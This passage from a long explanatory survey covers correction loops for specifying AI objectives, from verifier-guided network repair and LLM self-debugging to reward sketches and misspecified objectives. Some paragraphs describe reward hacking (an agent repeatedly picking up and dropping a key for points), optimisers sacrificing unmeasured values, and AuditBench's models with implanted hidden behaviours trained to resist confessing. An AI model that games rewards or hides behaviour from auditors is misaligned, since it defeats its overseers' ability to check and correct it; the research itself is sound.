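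A tolerance solves this problem. If a person ignores any shortfall of 0.01 or less, each objection raises θ by more than 0.01, so they can make at most 100 objections before θ is close enough to 1. Amin and colleagues' limit on mistakes also requires a tolerance, and it requires every weight to lie between −1 and 1. A small tolerance alone would not have stopped the loop in the example where θ rose from 0 to 1 to 2, because the network missed its requirement by a full unit every time.

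In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, returning any failure worked well. They repaired several types of network, including ones that recognise handwritten digits and ones that help aircraft avoid collisions. On these two types, a verifier that stopped at the first failure it found often needed more rounds than one that looked for the worst, but it usually finished sooner because each search was quicker. The loop runs forever only if the verifier keeps returning unhelpful failures, and an ordinary verifier has no particular tendency to do so. People may be less reliable, since they object to what they happen to notice, and the worst failures can be hard to see.

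### The 4/δ bound

If the solver is a language model, its proposals may contradict earlier answers, so any guarantee has to be probabilistic. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives such a guarantee for loops in which a language model writes software and a verifier checks it. The paper divides the work into four stages: writing the code, getting it to compile, finding invariants (facts that stay true each time the program repeats a step) and proving the program correct. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the model tries that stage again.

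The average number of attempts at one stage is 1/δ, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. With four stages, the expected number of rounds is

1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

The average is 4/δ rounds, which is 8 if δ is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.1. If the chance varies but never falls below δ, the average is at most 4/δ. The loop also finishes with probability 1 as long as δ is above zero.

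The calculation depends on the assumption that each attempt has the same positive chance of success, whatever has happened before. Critics of correction dispute this assumption. In the endless repair, the solver fixed every failure it received, yet its chance of finishing was zero in every round. The chance is also zero if the sketch leaves out the right completion.

Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 simulated trials, all of which finished. The simulations drew the number of attempts from the assumed distribution and took about a tenth of a second in total. No language model was involved, so the results confirm the formula but provide no evidence for the assumption. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real models for future work and accept that δ may drift during a long session. They suggest monitoring the success rate and clearing the model's context if it drops below 0.3.

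They cite success rates of 0.36 to 0.88 from earlier studies, mostly for first attempts, to show what values δ might take. Each rate is an average over many tasks, not the chance of success on one task. A rate of 0.5 could mean that a model has an even chance on every task and needs two attempts on average. It could also mean that the model always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half, so half of the loops would run for ever.

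Several studies have found that repeated attempts become less productive. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models debug their own solutions to short programming problems. Most lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) found a similar decline and suggested that capable models fix what they can early on, which leaves fewer solvable problems for later attempts. If so, the average success rate could fall even if the chance of solving any given problem stayed the same.

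The failed attempts themselves also seem to lower the chance of success. Adnan and Kuhn found that it can help to erase the conversation and start again from the original problem. If the only trouble were that the remaining problems are hard, starting again would be no better than carrying on. However, most of the 18 models were small or are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, solved 94% of the problems at the first attempt, which left too few failures to measure a decline.

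The guarantee can fail if the chance of passing a stage falls with each attempt. Suppose the chance starts at 50% and halves after each failure. About 29% of runs will then never pass that stage. If all four stages work this way, 74% of runs will never finish.

Newer models can get stuck too. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave each of five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, faulty Python programs that the model had failed to repair on its first attempt. Each model then had up to five more passes, each guided by a failing test. Most successful repairs came within two passes. After that, the models kept making similar changes in the same places. They used little or no extended reasoning, but in a separate test, more reasoning did not help. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), models had ten chances to correct their answers using high-quality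 feedback. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the feedback.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) had a much better result with a language model and a set of verification tools. All 15 runs, five on each of three case studies, finished in two or three rounds. Together, these studies suggest that it is reasonable to assume a steady chance of progress on tasks well within a model's abilities, but not on tasks where the model is stuck.

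Developers often cannot tell in advance which tasks those will be, but the formula can help them notice. In Dantas and colleagues' simulations with δ = 0.5, 99% of runs finished within 17 rounds. If a real loop is still running after that, its chance of success is probably below 0.5 and may be zero. Starting again or changing the sketch then makes more sense than waiting.

### What a finished loop proves

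A loop can stop for several reasons, and they justify very different conclusions.

| Why the loop stopped | What this proves, if all the answers were true |
|---|---|
| A complete check found no difference between the candidate and the target | The candidate is exactly right |
| A complete check found nothing that the candidate should not do | The candidate does nothing forbidden, but may fail to do things it should |
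| An incomplete check found no failure | The check did not find a failure |
| The candidate matched every case in a sample | The candidate is right on that sample |
| Only one completion still fits the answers | That completion is right, if the sketch contains the right one |
| No completion fits the answers | The sketch does not contain the right one |
| The time or money ran out | Nothing |

Boetius and colleagues' experiments show that an incomplete check can stop finding failures while some remain. To repair the digit-recognition network, they first used a search that was about ten times as fast as the verifier but could not prove that no failures remained. When the search found no more failures, they switched to the verifier, which often found enough new ones to require several more repairs.

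A human judge can rarely perform a complete check, but software can sometimes prove that only one completion is left. Jha and Seshia describe a "distinguishing input query", which asks for another completion that fits all the answers so far and a case where it differs from the current candidate. The person judges that case, and their answer removes at least one of the two. When no other completion fits, the loop can stop. The person only judges individual cases and never has to search for failures.

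For the shopping agent, a complaint about a needless question singled out (60, 4), but such a query could have done so instead. The rules (60, 4) and (40, 4) disagree about a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 4, so the software could have asked about that item without waiting for the person to complain.

Jha and Seshia cite a method that uses such queries to work out what disguised malware does, a task where checking candidates against a specification is difficult. When only one program remains, the method still makes a correctness query, because the right program may never have been among the candidates. Nobody can make that final check if the objective exists only in someone's head.

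### If the person changes their mind

Although people's wishes change, all these results assume that the target stays the same. Jha and Seshia's oracle never approves a case and later rejects it, and the hidden part of Amin and colleagues' reward is the same in every task.

Objections to bad purchases can make a rule stricter but can never relax it. Suppose the shopping agent has settled on (60, 4) after the three objections, and the person then gets a pay rise and would be happy with a limit of 80 dollars. Their earlier objection to a 70-dollar purchase has permanently removed every rule with a limit above 60, so the agent keeps asking about 70-dollar items. If the person can object only to purchases, they have nothing to object to, and the loop appears to have finished with the right rule. If they had wanted to lower the limit to 40 instead, a few more objections would have led the agent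 to (40, 4).

If the person can also object to needless questions, the conflict can at least be detected. They say the agent should have bought a 70-dollar item from a seller rated 5, which is the purchase they objected to before. No rule fits both answers. The person has changed their mind and the sketch contains the right rule, but the reasoning in the table implies that it does not.

The solver could record the date of each answer and drop older answers that conflict with newer ones. But rules it has removed can then return, so the proof that the loop ends no longer applies. If the objective changes only occasionally and someone notices each time, the developer can treat every change as the start of a new loop. With 25 completions and three changes, there would be four loops and at most 96 objections. This doesn't help if the person changes their mind faster than they can correct the agent.

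A better sketch can account for some changes. In Amin and colleagues' method, the task reward R can be different every time because the agent knows it. Similarly, if the shopping sketch set the price limit as a share of the person's income, an agent that knew the income could adjust to a pay rise without correction.

Even a formal specification can go out of date. A proof that the agent never spends more than 60 dollars without asking is still valid after the pay rise, but the person no longer wants that rule. The verifier cannot detect this, so someone has to ask the person again from time to time.

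## What the judgments cost

Every answer the loop needs takes up the person's time, including answers to repeated questions. The total work depends on the number of rounds, the work behind each answer and the work of producing each candidate, which for an agent may mean training a new policy. Reducing one of these often increases another. For example, a solver that chooses its questions well needs fewer answers, but it may have to compute hundreds of candidates to do so.

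### Halving the possibilities

The number of rounds can be small. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a solver that keeps every completion that fits the answers so far and decides each case by majority vote. The shopping agent would buy an item if more than half of the remaining rules would buy it, and would otherwise ask. If the person reports a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong about that case, and the solver removes them. With N completions, this takes at most log₂ N corrections, rounded down, which is four for the 25 shopping rules, 19 for a million completions and 300 for a sketch with 2³⁰⁰. Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid applies a similar idea to continuous weights, although each correction may remove a much smaller share of the possibilities.

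The guarantee depends on the person reporting both bad purchases and needless questions. It also allows the solver to propose something that the sketch cannot express. For example, at the start, a majority of the 25 rules would allow purchases of up to 20 dollars from sellers rated 3 or more, up to 40 dollars from sellers rated 4 or more, and up to 60 dollars from sellers rated 5. No single combination of price limit and minimum rating produces that behaviour.

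In this example the majority's answer is a sensible shopping rule, but a majority vote can also give an incoherent answer. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, point out that a majority of rankings may put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is not a ranking. Objectives could have the same problem, since no reward function can score three outcomes that way. Angluin adds that in most domains the list of surviving completions is too long to store. A solver can estimate the vote from a sample of completions, but this requires a way to sample them fairly.

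### The fewest examples that could be enough

Three well-chosen examples single out the rule that the person wants, (60, 4):

- Buy a 60-dollar item from a seller rated 4. Only 12 of the 25 rules would do this.
- Ask about a 70-dollar item from a seller rated 5. This leaves the four rules with a limit of 60 and a required rating of 4 or less.
- Ask about a 50-dollar item from a seller rated 3. Only (60, 4) is left.

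Two examples could not identify the target in the shopping sketch, because a higher limit, a lower rating and a stricter rule each take a separate example to rule out. The teaching dimension of a sketch is the smallest number of examples that can identify its hardest target. For the shopping sketch, it is three.

Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of examples a loop needs to be able to identify any possible target. Because the proof is based only on examples, the bound holds when the examples alone must identify the target. An oracle that can truthfully confirm a correct candidate may end the loop sooner.

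A complete check can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a person trusts at most one of 1,000 shops. A single example of buying from the trusted shop identifies it, but if they trust none, it takes 1,000 examples to establish that, because any shop left out might be the trusted one. A complete check could accept the candidate "buy from no shop" without any examples. A person who cannot do a complete check would have to go through every shop.

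Even when a small set of examples exists, finding the smallest set is hard. Each example rules out some of the wrong completions, and the task is to rule out all of them with as few examples as possible. Jha and Seshia show that this is as hard as set cover, the NP-complete problem of covering a collection of items with the fewest available sets. The teacher also has to know the target. Someone who could pick the three purchases above would already know the numbers 60 and 4, and could type them in.

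### What people volunteer

People who object to whatever catches their attention may need many more than three examples. In the original run of the shopping agent, the solver tried permissive rules first and reached (60, 4) after three objections. Suppose the person instead always objects to the most glaring purchase the candidate allows, which is the most expensive item from the worst-rated seller. Under the first candidate, (100, 1), this is a 100-dollar item from a seller rated 1. No other rule allows that purchase, so the objection removes only one rule. The next candidate is (100, 2), and objecting to a 100-dollar item from a seller rated 2 removes only one more.

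At this rate, the person needs 13 objections to get down to the same 12 rules as before: five to eliminate the 100-dollar limit, five for the 80-dollar limit and three for the rules that combine a 60-dollar limit with too low a rating. Most rules would avoid a glaring failure, so objecting to such a failure eliminates few of them. A 70-dollar purchase from a top-rated seller is much less shocking, but objecting to it eliminates all ten rules with a limit of 80 or 100 dollars.

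The worst case is even worse when the solver has to propose a real completion of the sketch. Suppose the person trusts exactly one of the 1,000 shops, and the solver proposes one shop at a time. If the person only objects to the proposed shop, they may have to object 999 times. But each wrong proposal also leaves out the right shop. If the person picked one of these two mistakes at random, they would name the right shop after about two objections on average. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, prove a general version. With N completions, the solver may need a number of proposals proportional to N in the worst case, but an average of at most log₂ N if the counterexamples are random.

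Braverman and colleagues extend the result to any "symmetric" source of counterexamples, meaning one that would pick the same case if the candidate and the target were swapped. They are thinking of deployed systems such as language models, which developers revise after users flag bad responses. But people's complaints are probably not symmetric. A person who reports every bad purchase but ignores needless questions is more like the one who says "not that shop" 999 times.

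Flagging a choice as wrong also gives less information than correcting it when the agent has more than two options. If the agent can only buy or ask, a flag on one identifies the other as right, but if it chooses among k products, a flag leaves k − 1 possibilities. Braverman and colleagues show that using flags instead of corrections can multiply the number of rounds by a factor of order k log k.

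### Checking the last answer by sampling

Somebody has to decide when to accept a candidate, even if the loop needs few corrections. Angluin doubted that a human expert could reliably answer a correctness query, and suggested instead drawing cases at random from the situations the candidate will face and having the expert judge each one. Any case the candidate fails becomes the next counterexample, and the loop stops if it passes them all.

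The required number of cases follows from a short calculation. A candidate that is wrong in at least a fraction ε of cases passes q random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). Every new candidate is another opportunity for a bad one to pass by luck, so later candidates need more checks. For the i-th candidate, the number is

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

This keeps the chance of wrongly accepting that candidate to at most δ/2ⁱ, so the chances add up to less than δ however many candidates there are. The table uses δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence, and an assumed ten seconds per check.

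| Error rate to rule out | Checks for the first candidate | Checks for the tenth candidate | Time to check the first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 369 | 993 | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 37,000 | about 99,000 | 102 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.7 million | about 9.9 million | 10,250 hours |

Checking a bad candidate usually takes much less work than this, because the checking stops at the first failure. Most of the work goes into checking the candidate that passes.

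An hour of checking is reasonable for a shopping agent that is wrong in less than 1% of cases, but it doesn't protect against a rare disaster, such as a purchase that empties the person's bank account. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about five years of full-time work, and another disagreement at the end would mean starting again. The cart-pole policy that König and colleagues found to fail from 12 of 100 million starting states would need about 31 million random checks. A simulator can run that many because software can detect when a pole has fallen, but no person could judge them all.

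Sampling also counts every mistake equally, and the 369 checks provide little evidence of how the agent will do if it later shops in a different country.

### Comparing designs instead of finding faults

Software can save people work by choosing what to ask them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Synthesis*, built such a loop for engineers who decide how traffic flows through large computer networks. The engineers want high throughput, the amount of data delivered, and low latency, the delay, but improving one often worsens the other. They normally have to write their preferred balance as a formula, such as

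2 × throughput − 9 × latency − max(throughput − 350, 0) − 10 × max(latency − 28, 0)

Under this formula, extra throughput is worth half as much above 350, and extra latency counts more than twice as much above 28. Few people could state these numbers directly, so Wang and colleagues leave them as holes and have the engineer judge concrete network designs instead.

An earlier version of the idea asked the engineer to compare any two designs that were ranked differently by two objectives not yet ruled out. It then computed the best design for an objective that fitted the answers. When Wang and colleagues tested this on the formula above, the resulting design achieved only about 60% of the best possible reward and hardly improved over the first 100 questions. The method did not select pairs for how informative they were, and its questions were aimed at learning the objective rather than finding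 a good design.

Net10Q searches for the objective and the design together. It keeps a pool of candidate objectives, each paired with the best design for that objective, and can ask two kinds of question. In a Compare query, the user sees two designs and says which is better, or that they are equally good. In a Propose query, the user sees one design and says whether it is better than the best so far. If it is, it becomes the new best. For each possible question, Net10Q works out how many candidate designs each answer would eliminate, then asks the question whose least helpful answer would eliminate the most.

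The engineer can stop at any point and keep the best design found, so the loop doesn't have to identify the exact objective. Wang and colleagues score a design by the share of feasible designs it equals or beats. In their worked example, the first design scored 32.8%, the third scored 92.8%, and the best after seven questions scored 97.8%.

They prove that after n questions the median quality is at least

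2^(−1/(n + 1))

or about 94% after ten questions and 99.3% after 100. Each answer removes at least one candidate, so the final design is the best of at least n + 1 randomly drawn ones. This is slow progress towards perfection, but it can be much faster when there are two competing measures with diminishing returns and the engineer can blend any two designs. The candidates then form a line from one extreme to the other, and a comparison of two neighbours in the middle removes about half of them. In this case, the guaranteed shortfall from 100% shrinks by about a third with each question. Two of the four network problems in the study met these conditions.

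Wang and colleagues tested Net10Q on those four problems and seven real network layouts. Software answered the questions according to a hidden objective. The baseline repeatedly picked an objective at random and proposed the best design for it, without using the answers to narrow the pool. Net10Q needed five questions or fewer to match the quality the baseline reached in ten. Its final designs achieved at least 99% of the true optimum where the researchers could compute it.

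Another test made the simulated engineer inconsistent by adding random noise to its opinion of each design. The noise had a standard deviation of up to 20% of the gap between an average design and the best one. Quality fell as the noise increased but stayed fairly high, and Net10Q still beat the baseline when the two were compared at the 10% level. Net10Q handles contradictory answers by running backup copies of the search that each ignore some of the answers. If no objective fits every answer, a copy that has kept as many as possible takes over.

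In a pilot study, 17 people, most of them networking researchers or practitioners, chose their own policy for sharing bandwidth among four classes of traffic. They answered up to ten questions each and thought about each one for 8 to 12 seconds on average, so a full session took about two minutes of thought. All 14 participants who rated the result said it was consistent or somewhat consistent with their policy. The other three took part before the researchers added the rating question. For every participant, at least one objective fitted all of their answers.

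This is encouraging, because Net10Q had no information about what form the users' objectives took. But the study had no comparison group, so people might have been nearly as happy with a reasonable default. The users were also judging bandwidth allocations, which are short lists of numbers. Judging what an agent did over a week could take far longer than ten seconds.

### Paying for each candidate

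The short sessions also depend on candidates being quick to compute. The later version of Net10Q computes a pool of up to 1,000 objectives and their best designs before the engineer answers any questions. Each design takes less than a second on most networks and up to about 15 seconds in the hardest cases. In one test, a pool of 300 was enough to reach over 99% of the optimum after ten questions.

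For an agent, each entry in the pool could be a trained policy. If training one takes an hour, a pool of 300 takes 300 machine-hours. Most of the reward-design searches in the BIRD study trained 40 policies. Developers can train policies in parallel so that the person need not wait 300 hours, but somebody still has to pay for the computing time. When training is expensive, it makes sense to ask several questions about each policy, or to ask about individual cases that need no new policy.

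Choosing the questions also takes computing time. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that use a neural network to recognise images, such as one that counts the transactions above 5 dollars in a handwritten ledger. If the network misreads a digit, an ordinary solver may discard the right program because its output looks wrong. The paper's tool, SmartLabel, keeps several plausible readings and can ask the user what the digit is. Like Net10Q, it ranks questions higher when even the least helpful answer would rule out many programs. To save time, it first quickly computes an upper limit on how much each question could achieve, and skips any question that can't beat the best one found so far. SmartLabel identified the right program in 98% of 112 tasks after an average of 4.9 rounds, while earlier methods managed at most 65%.

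### Machines that look for failures

AI models can also search for failures, so that people only have to confirm them. If an agent fails in one case out of 100, a person who checks cases at random has to check about 100 to find a failure. If half of a model's warnings are right, the person has to check only about two warnings to find one.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for AI-generated video advertisements. A common fault is that the product on screen differs from the real one. For example, a suitcase may have a wheel in the wrong place. Models compared each scene with the catalogue photos and listed possible faults, which reviewers accepted or rejected.

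| | Warnings shown | Warnings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which reviewers marked the product wrong | 58% | 26% |
| Median time per review | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| Approximate cost per review | $1.40 | $1.00 |

With the warnings visible, reviewers took about 1.4 times as long per review and marked more than twice as many faults. The extra time alone doesn't explain the increase, because reviewers who spent at least 4.1 minutes without warnings still marked only 35% of scenes. One reviewer also seemed to tire without warnings, marking 25% of scenes in the first third of the advertisements and 12% in the last. The same reviewer's marks on these advertisements had stayed fairly steady when the warnings were visible.

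Some of the extra marks may be wrong. On scenes that people had labelled without seeing the model's output, only 46% of the model's warnings about the product were correct, yet reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of the warnings they saw. Both figures could be accurate if the main study contained more faulty scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust.

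The chosen setting allowed many false alarms because missing a fault is worse than having to reject a warning. A stricter setting would have made 71% of the warnings correct but caught only 15 of 29 faulty scenes. The models also missed problems. In 60 of the 88 reviews where reviewers reported a script problem, the model had found nothing wrong with the script, so reviewers could not rely on it to decide when to skip the script question.

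How useful such a critic is depends heavily on how common failures are. The published figures imply that this one caught about nine in ten faulty scenes and wrongly flagged about a third of the good ones. That is useful when a quarter of the scenes are faulty. If only 1% were faulty, fewer than three in 100 of its warnings would be right, and the person would have to check nearly 40 warnings to find one real fault. A critic for a mostly reliable agent therefore needs a far lower rate of false alarms.

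Critic models have had a higher hit rate on program code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) translate generated code into structured English and have a model question the lines that may not match the request. Between 55% and 66% of its questions led to a change in the code. The share of correct programs was initially between 28.7% and 73.2%, depending on the benchmark and the model, and rose to between 65.4% and 93.5%. However, the answers in these tests came from a simulated user that could see a correct solution.

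With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per task on general programming problems, but 86 per task on programs based on finance papers. In a study with eight real users, it slowed them down on short tasks, but on longer ones it balanced time and correctness better than most of the alternatives.

AI reviews of scientific papers also find many problems but raise many false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human review on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, by 60.0% to 48.2%. But its individual criticisms were correct less often, and AI reviews overlapped with one another much more than human reviews. A second AI critic may therefore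 add less than a second person would.

People who used AI reviews at a large conference also saw them as an addition to human reviews. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 46.6% of the reviewers and committee members surveyed agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

Researchers have built similar tools to look for misbehaviour in AI models. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Petri, in which an auditor model tests a researcher's suspicion by inventing scenarios, talking to the target model over many turns and simulating the results of its actions. Another tool, Bloom, examines particular kinds of misbehaviour in more depth. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well automated auditing works by implanting hidden behaviours in 56 language models and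 having an AI investigator look for them. Success varied greatly with the training method. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder. An auditor that does well on one set of models may therefore miss the same kind of problem in an agent trained differently.

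A critic's warnings also aren't a random sample of the agent's behaviour, so they can't show how often the agent fails. A developer can use a critic to find most of the counterexamples, but to claim that the agent is wrong in less than 1% of cases, they still need to check several hundred random cases, including ones the critic passed.

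## Whether the sketch can express the intended objective

A solver can find only rules that its sketch can express, however many judgments it receives. Suppose the owner of the shopping agent also wants it to ask before buying any medicine, whatever the price or seller. The sketch has one hole for the price limit and one for the minimum rating, and no way of filling them produces a rule about medicine.

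The agent then buys a 15-dollar medicine from a seller rated 5, and the person objects. All 25 completions allow this purchase, even the most cautious one, (20, 5). This one truthful objection therefore removes every completion, including (60, 4), which was correct for everything except medicine. The loop then stops and reports that no completion fits.

This failure at least shows the person that the sketch needs to change, but not how, because the objection would look the same if they disliked that particular seller. If nobody orders medicine during the corrections, the same gap goes unnoticed. The loop ends at (60, 4) as before, and the agent buys medicine without asking the first time it gets the chance.

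When the sketch lacks the relevant feature, the solver can also attribute an objection to a feature the sketch does have. Suppose the agent has reached (60, 4) and the first medicine it buys costs 50 dollars, again from a seller rated 5. After the person objects, ten completions still fit, all with a price limit of 20 or 40 dollars, and the solver picks (40, 1). The agent now asks about ordinary 50-dollar purchases but buys anything up to 40 dollars without asking, even from the worst-rated sellers, and that still includes medicine.

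### A reward function with holes

Sketches of reward functions have the same weakness. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, the same pair who put a model checker in the loop, wrote reward functions as short programs with holes. In one of their tasks, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. By default it gets a reward only at the goal, which it seldom reaches by chance. The sketch therefore responds to five events, each with an unknown number of points:

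- ?1 for reaching the goal
- ?2 for unlocking the door
- ?3 for closing the door
- ?4 for picking up the key
- ?5 for dropping the key

The program can also check what the agent has already done. For example, it can stop penalizing dropping the key once the agent has unlocked the door.

These numbers can go wrong in the same way as those of the delivery robot that waited beside the door. Suppose picking up the key earns 4 points, dropping it costs 3 and reaching the goal earns 20. The agent gains 1 point each time it picks up the key and drops it again, so 50 repetitions earn 50 points, far more than the goal. Zhou and Li let the engineer rule this out with a symbolic constraint, a condition that the numbers in the holes must satisfy:

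?4 + ?5 ≤ 0

If picking up the key gives a reward of 4, one constraint requires a penalty of at least 4 for dropping it, so repeatedly picking it up and dropping it yields no net reward. Another constraint makes reaching the goal worth at least as much as any other event. An engineer who foresees a problem can exclude every completion of the sketch that has it before training starts, whereas a person who objects to behaviour has to see the problem occur first.

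Infinitely many completions still satisfy the constraints. To choose among them, the method uses an expert's demonstrations instead of counterexamples.

1. The software trains an agent on the reward given by its current best guess at the numbers.
2. A neural network learns to distinguish the agent's runs from the expert's.
3. The software shifts its guess towards numbers whose high-scoring runs the network would mistake for the expert's, with a penalty for breaking the constraints. It then returns to step 1.

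The network works roughly like a verifier, because any difference it detects counts against the current numbers. But it never refutes a completion outright, and the procedure always ends with some set of numbers. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the sketch may contain no reward that matches the expert exactly. In that case the software returns the closest match, so a missing feature would not leave it without a solution, whereas the medicine did leave the shopping agent's solver without one.

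Within these limits the method worked well. On an 8-by-8 grid, agents learned the task with less experience than they needed under the default reward, while two methods that learned a neural network reward from demonstrations failed almost completely. The sketch method did as well with one demonstration as with ten. The completed reward also sped up training on a 16-by-16 grid, and a reward learned in a two-room maze also worked in a nine-room maze. The maze task was harder, though, and performance dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations.

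The results depended on the demonstrations as well as the sketch. When Zhou and Li filled the holes with random numbers that satisfied the constraints, agents in one task needed more experience than with the default reward. Without the constraints, the method still solved the small key-and-door task, but more slowly.

All three tasks had a clear goal, and the engineer had already named the events that mattered. If the grid also contained a vase that the person did not want broken, no choice of the five numbers could express that preference.

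### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

A shopping rule that omits medicine does harm only when someone needs medicine. An omission can be more damaging in an objective that an agent maximises, because the agent may score higher by sacrificing whatever the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens.

The model describes the world by L attributes, and the person always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The agent maximizes an objective that covers only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

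If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest value in that state. Otherwise the agent could reduce one of those attributes further, use the freed resources on something in the objective, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A balanced system can have 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, the total value rises at first, so a designer who checked early would see an improvement, but it later falls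 below where it began.

Losses can be much larger than this. Write U(s) for how much the person values a state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The main theorem requires that, for every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the person's utility down to any level, however low. If it does not hold, some incomplete objectives can avoid this.

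Whether leaving an attribute out of the objective does harm depends on the person's utility function. Suppose there are two attributes with x + y ≤ 0, and the person's utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each extra unit of x adds less utility and each further loss of y removes more. At x = y = 0 the utility is −2. An agent whose objective includes only x will move to x = 5, y = −5, where the utility is about −148, and then continue in the same direction. If the utility were 2x + y instead, the same agent would keep increasing it, because each unit of x adds 2 and the matching loss of y subtracts only 1.

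The condition is plausible because diminishing returns are common in the things people value. The assumption that the agent optimises without limit is harder to meet, since few current agents could reduce anything that far. The theorem also does not specify how soon the losses begin.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell next let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee that utility will rise, because an agent could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before the person had time to react. The safest policy would be to switch the agent off immediately. They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for its objective. Utility is then guaranteed to rise if the objective always covers the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource, and if the person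 updates it before the agent has changed too much. In the recommendation example, these are whichever attributes are scarcest, so the designer would have to keep switching between them.

Even then, the process can stop before it reaches the best state. It is sure to get there if the agent can also hold everything outside its objective constant and the person always picks the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource.

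Updating therefore helps when an objective is too short to include everything at once. The person still has to know which attributes matter most at each step and be able to include them in the objective. The owner of the shopping agent knows that medicine matters, but the sketch has no hole for it.

### Detecting that nothing fits

A solver that allows for human error may never conclude that its sketch is inadequate, because it can attribute any mismatch to clumsiness. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how much clumsiness it would have to assume. Their model of the person is

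P(behaviour | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the behaviour under θ)

Here θ is a list of weights on the features the robot knows, and β is how closely the person's behaviour follows those weights. A β of 0 describes someone acting at random, and a very large β describes someone who makes no mistakes. Most methods fix β in advance and infer only θ, but this one infers both. If some θ explains what the person did, the most plausible β for that θ is high. If the most plausible β is low for every θ, the robot probably can't represent the right objective.

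Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low for every objective.

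But when the person guiding the arm started in a different place, some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. After one of these demonstrations, the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. The solver made the same mistake with the 50-dollar medicine when it treated the price as the problem. Other people guided the arm without regard to the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low when it combined all 12, so varied evidence can reveal a missing feature that a single case does not.

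The method can also raise a false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it immediately. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor fit, even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot found the right objective.

People can also correct the robot by pushing it as it moves. The robot then compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table can push straight down. Someone who turns the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, but they use much more force than lowering it required. The extra force makes it unlikely that they meant to change the cup's distance from the table, so the robot barely changes its weights.

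Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 more participants. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, this approach brought its behaviour significantly closer to what participants were trying to teach than learning fully from every push did. When the robot had the feature, the two approaches did not differ significantly.

Ignoring a correction protects the other weights, but it leaves the cup tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working on its own task near someone might discard a correction it cannot explain, while one sharing a task with them should stop and ask. A shopping agent should ask, because if it discards the person's objection to a 15-dollar medicine, it will buy the next one too. The person may answer that they made a mistake, which can also produce a low β.

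Detection becomes harder as the robot considers more objectives, because at least one will usually explain any single correction reasonably well. Bobu and colleagues expect that the robot would then need many more corrections to show that no single objective explains them all.

### The cost of a richer sketch

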